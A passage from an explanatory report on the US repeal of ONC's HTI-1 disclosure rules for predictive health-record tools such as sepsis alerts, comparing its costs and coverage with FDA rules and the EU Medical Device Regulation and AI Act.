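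That estimate is uncertain. ONC assumed that annual maintenance costs 12% of initial development and that the repeal would remove 80% of that maintenance cost. It acknowledged that it knew of no published evidence that would directly inform its general method of estimating maintenance costs. The estimate could also be too low, since developers told ONC that it had badly underestimated the cost of a different criterion, on testing whether software is safe and easy to use.

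ONC once thought better sepsis models might save $3 billion. Ten years of disclosures at the highest annual cost comes to $584 million, about a fifth of that amount, and at the lowest annual cost the total is about 2% of it. By this rough comparison, the disclosures could have paid for themselves by achieving only a small part of the predicted savings. But $3 billion was the top of ONC's range, and if hospitals never acted on the disclosures, even the lowest cost would have been wasted.

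### How much of the $1.55 billion comes from model cards?

The $1.55 billion in headlines about HTI-5 is the expected savings from the whole rule. Pennic reports that it is a net present value, meaning what all expected future savings are worth today. ONC expects net savings of $108.1 million every year from 2027, with no end date, and discounts them at 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion, which matches the headline figure apart from rounding.

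If the proposal's estimate for decision support still holds, those changes account for 6% to 54% of the annual savings. In present value, that is roughly $97 million to $835 million. These figures are rough because they compare an estimate from the proposal with a total from the final rule. They also include the savings from ending the risk management duty, so model cards alone account for a smaller share.

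ONC estimated that its original proposal would save 1.4 million hours in the first year. The decision support changes would have supplied at most 30% of that. ONC then decided to keep many of the other criteria it had planned to cut, so decision support probably accounts for a larger share of the remaining savings.

### Who pays after the repeal?

When ONC issued HTI-1, it assumed vendors might pass the costs of compliance on to customers through higher fees. In HTI-5, it assumes vendors will invest the savings in new technology "rather than directly reduce costs on their end users". Hospitals might benefit from better products, but ONC did not estimate how much that would be worth.

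It also counted only one cost in its proposal, the time needed to read the rule, which it estimated at $284,132 for 644 readers. It did not include the time hospitals would spend obtaining information that vendors would no longer have to provide.

That omission could matter, because a vendor can describe a tool once for all its customers. Suppose a vendor spends 40 hours a year updating the description of a sepsis alert that 200 hospitals use. If the vendor stops and each hospital spends one hour getting the same information, the hospitals spend a total of 200 hours, and the vendor must also answer their questions. But if only ten hospitals want the information, the repeal saves time overall. Whether the repeal saves money for the health system as a whole therefore depends on how many hospitals would have used the disclosures, which ONC did not measure.

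Some hospitals will need the information whether or not ONC requires it. California's letter describes an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. It led to more double-booking of poor and marginalized patients. The attorney general has warned that double-booking patients based on such predictions could break state law. A California hospital that wants to use such a tool will have to ask the vendor what data the tool uses.

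Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require an update whenever the vendor changes the model. Unlike a federal rule, a contract lets a hospital ask for the figures it needs, such as the false alarm rate, and spares hospitals that would never read a disclosure from paying for one. But the vendor has to agree, and a large hospital chain has much more bargaining power than a small rural hospital.

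Vendors may keep publishing the disclosures for a while because they have already built the software to display them. WEDI warned that once certification no longer requires certain features, developers might leave them alone at first, then drop older ones as their products evolve. Source attribute information could become outdated even sooner, because a vendor can keep the display but stop updating the information in it.

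## Which tools did the rule miss, and how does the EU AI Act treat them?

HTI-1's disclosure duty covered a predictive tool only if a developer of certified health IT supplied it. Hospitals also buy tools from companies outside the certification program, and some build their own, so a hospital could run two similar sepsis alerts and receive a description of only one. Under EU law, the duties that apply to a tool depend mainly on its purpose and risk, whichever company sells it. But the AI Act's main duties for medical devices don't apply until August 2028, and hospitals that build their own tools can avoid many of them.

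### How ONC narrowed the duty

In 2023, ONC proposed that developers attest whether their software "enables or interfaces with" predictive tools. Software enabled a tool if it ran the tool's calculations itself, even if another company had written the tool. It interfaced with a tool if it launched an outside model or showed users that model's output. Developers that answered yes would have had further duties for source attributes and risk management. The wording would have covered most predictive tools that clinicians saw inside their records software.

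Vendors objected that the phrase was vague and impossible to comply with. Hospitals can connect outside apps to certified software through a standard interface, often without any contract between the vendor and the app's maker. The vendor might not know about the app and could not force its maker to describe it. ONC acknowledged that a vendor might answer no and a single hospital might connect an outside alert months later. It was unclear whether the vendor would then have to change its answer and take on the extra duties. Some commenters also doubted that ONC had legal authority over software outside its program.

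In the final rule, ONC replaced the proposed wording with "supplied by" so that a vendor's duties would depend on its own decisions rather than its customers'. ONC also dropped the attestation, but it required certified software to have fields for source attributes even if the vendor supplied no predictive tools.

The narrower wording made the rule workable for vendors, but it left hospitals to get information from outside companies on their own. Hospitals are better placed than vendors to ask for it, because they usually have a contract with the company whose tool they use.

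### One sepsis model from three makers

Suppose a records vendor, an uncertified company and a hospital each offer the same sepsis model, with the same inputs and error rates. HTI-1 treats the three versions as follows.

| | Records vendor's alert | Uncertified company's alert | Hospital's own alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must describe the model | The vendor | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who must analyze and reduce its risks | The vendor | Nobody | Nobody |
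| Public summary of risk management | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Fields for source attributes in the records software | Required, and the vendor fills them in | Required, but may stay empty | Required, but may stay empty |

The table assumes that the hospital buys the uncertified company's alert separately. If the records vendor included the same alert in its own product, the vendor would have to describe it, even if the model were unchanged.

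The same limit applies to laboratories. If an outside laboratory uses a predictive algorithm to produce a test result and sends the result to the patient's record, the records vendor generally has no duty to describe the algorithm.

ONC also excluded from HTI-1 any models that rely only on unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without being given a correct answer for each case. One example is a program that groups patients by how similar their records are. ONC reasoned that accuracy and fairness are hard to assess without a specified outcome to check against, and believed that hospitals rarely used such models. It did not exclude administrative tools, despite requests to limit the rule to clinical decisions.

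### Undisclosed tools and unequal competition

The gap in coverage led to two criticisms. The first is that patients remain exposed to tools that nobody has to describe. A missed case of sepsis is equally dangerous whether the tool came from a certified vendor or a start-up, and a nurse may not see any difference on the screen.

The other criticism came from certified developers, who told ONC that it was "unacceptable" for other technology companies with similar health AI products to escape the same oversight. The complaint has some merit, because a certified vendor had to spend money describing its sepsis alert while an uncertified rival did not. But certified vendors also have an advantage, because they control the software that an outside alert must fit into. It is unclear which effect was larger.

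These criticisms point to opposite remedies. Extending the duty to every maker would close the gap for patients and hold competitors to the same rules. ONC could not easily do this through certification, which reaches uncertified companies only indirectly, so the extension would probably need action by Congress or another agency. ONC could more easily have kept its proposal that software should flag missing information about outside tools. The flag would have shown the hospital that the uncertified company's alert lacked a description, though it would not have supplied one.

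ONC chose to drop the disclosure duty. In the final HTI-5 rule, it argued more generally that lower barriers to certification would increase competition and give providers more choice. The repeal removes the certified vendors' disadvantage, but does so by ending the only disclosure duty in the table above.

The California Department of Justice replied that ONC's standards influence the whole industry even though certification is voluntary, because buyers are more likely to trust and adopt a certified product. This is plausible, since a hospital that receives a full description of its vendor's sepsis alert might start to expect one from other companies. But the department gave no example of an uncertified company that had published source attributes for this reason, and the argument is also no answer to the vendors' complaint about unequal costs.

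### Does other federal law cover safety?

ONC defended the repeal by arguing that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But in HTI-1 it had described its own authority and the FDA's as "separate and distinct" and refused to exempt medical devices. Mondaq's *ONC steps into AI regulation by imposing requirements for predictive decision support* observed that HTI-1 appeared to add requirements for AI that the FDA already regulated. ONC expected the extra work to be modest, because device makers would already have much of the information.

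FDA regulation covers only part of the gap. In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
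- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

A sepsis alert is likely to fail this test. The FDA's 2022 guidance included, as an example of a device, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. In a January 2026 revision, the FDA relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The change probably helps less urgent tools more than sepsis alerts, because a nurse who must act within minutes has little time to review how a model reached its result.

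If a sepsis alert is a device, its maker may need FDA authorization before selling it, which is a much stronger check than HTI-1 provided. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registration when they make devices solely for use in their own practice, but it is unclear how far this exemption covers a hospital's data science team that builds its own alert.

Many other tools in health records are not devices. Nonalgorithmic points out that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left for these tools after the repeal. FDA authorization is also an imperfect guarantee of how well a device works. The FDA had authorized more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, but Conteh and colleagues found evidence that approval before sale was inconsistent with performance in practice.

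The nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bars health care providers that receive federal funding from discriminating through their use of decision support tools. Since May 2025 they have had to look for tools that use inputs such as race, age or disability, and they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation concerning gender identity but left the duties on race, age and disability in place. ONC still relied on the rule when it finalized HTI-5 a year later.

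The rule reaches further than HTI-1 in one respect: it covers all three sepsis alerts, because the duty falls on the hospital that uses them. But it concerns discrimination, not accuracy, so an alert that missed half of all sepsis cases in every group of patients could comply. Checking a tool's inputs can also miss bias. For example, the algorithm that used health care costs as a proxy for medical need was biased even though race was not an input.

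ONC's argument is therefore strongest for urgent alerts that the FDA treats as devices and weak for tools outside FDA review, because no other federal rule requires makers of those tools to show that the tools work.

### The same three alerts in Europe

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease. This definition covers a sepsis alert whether it is part of a records system or a separate product.

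The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alert would probably be in class IIb or III. Devices in all three classes must be assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organization designated by a national authority.

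The AI Act builds on this system by classifying AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. The records vendor's alert and the uncertified company's alert would both meet this test, so the two companies would have the same duties.

The hospital's own alert would probably not be high-risk as a medical device if the hospital can make it without a notified body. A hospital can do this for its own patients if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs well enough. It must also have a suitable quality management system, ensure the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and not transfer the device to another organization.

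The alert could still be high-risk because of how the hospital uses it. The AI Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. If staff used the alert to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital could take on the same duties as a company that sells AI, although it could do the conformity assessment itself.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk tools

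The table compares the AI Act's main duties, as adopted in 2024, with those in HTI-1.

| Subject | AI Act | HTI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Analyze and reduce risks, and publish a summary |
| Data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | Describe the training data |
| Information for users | Provide instructions covering the system's purpose, performance, risks and limits | Provide the 31 source attributes |
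| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it and override its output | Describe the tool's intended role in decisions |
| Accuracy | Achieve an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions | Report measures of validity, with no minimum |
| Check before sale | Pass a conformity assessment, with a notified body for most medical AI | Attest to compliance, with no laboratory test |

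The two approaches differ most in who judges the tool. HTI-1 left that to the hospital, whereas in the EU a notified body can stop a company from selling a sepsis alert by refusing to certify it. The AI Act also requires hospitals to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, so the maker of an alert that catches 70% of sepsis cases must persuade the notified body that this rate is appropriate for the intended use. Two notified bodies could reach different conclusions, although technical standards should eventually make their decisions more consistent.

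### When the EU rules apply

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021, so makers of sepsis alerts already need clinical evidence and, in most cases, a notified body's approval. The AI Act's high-risk duties will come later. The EU postponed them through a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

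- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The original date was August 2027.

A sepsis alert already on the market by the relevant date will generally fall under the high-risk duties only if its maker later changes the design significantly, so some older alerts could remain exempt for years.

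The AI Act's treatment of medical devices could change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Device law could then impose some of those duties instead. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to the proposal.

### Cost, overlap and delay

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the AI Act for overregulation and for demanding too much of high-risk systems. A small company has fewer customers over which to spread the cost of documentation and assessment, so the same duties could burden it more than a large records vendor. Applying the same rules to all sellers removes the unfairness that certified US vendors complained about, but it could also leave hospitals with fewer products.

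Part of the cost comes from overlap between device law and the AI Act, which both require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The Act lets companies combine this paperwork, and a notified body can check both sets of requirements in one assessment. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, lists removing double regulation among the aims of the 2026 agreement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release about the vote, emphasizes that the amendment keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

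Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The delay spares companies from guessing what "appropriate" accuracy means, but it also makes patients wait for the added protection.

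### Can users find the information they need?

The AI Act's instructions for use may share a weakness with HTI-1's disclosures, because one document has to serve many kinds of reader. In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers in Europe. They simplified the Act's required contents into 12 section titles and drew up 24 questions that users might ask about a medical AI device. Each participant saw two of the questions and chose the section most likely to answer each one.

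Participants agreed well on some topics. For example, 71% chose the same section when asked where to find out whether a person oversees the device. But only 47% agreed on where to find out whether anyone had tested that the device works as expected, and only 19% on where to learn which features of a medical situation it takes into account. For 15 of the 24 questions, no section got more than half of the answers.

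The groups also had different priorities. Health professionals ranked training in how to use the device seventh in importance, while managers ranked it 21st. These rankings are rough because only about ten health professionals rated each question.

The study is better evidence about the section titles than about the instructions as a whole. Participants did not see a complete document that they could search, and the researchers did not test whether they would understand one. Some questions, such as whether insurance covers the treatment, also go beyond what the Act requires the instructions to answer. Spagnolli and colleagues recommend testing drafts with users, organizing the information for different readers and leaving space for details about local use. HTI-1's editable source attributes already allowed for such details.
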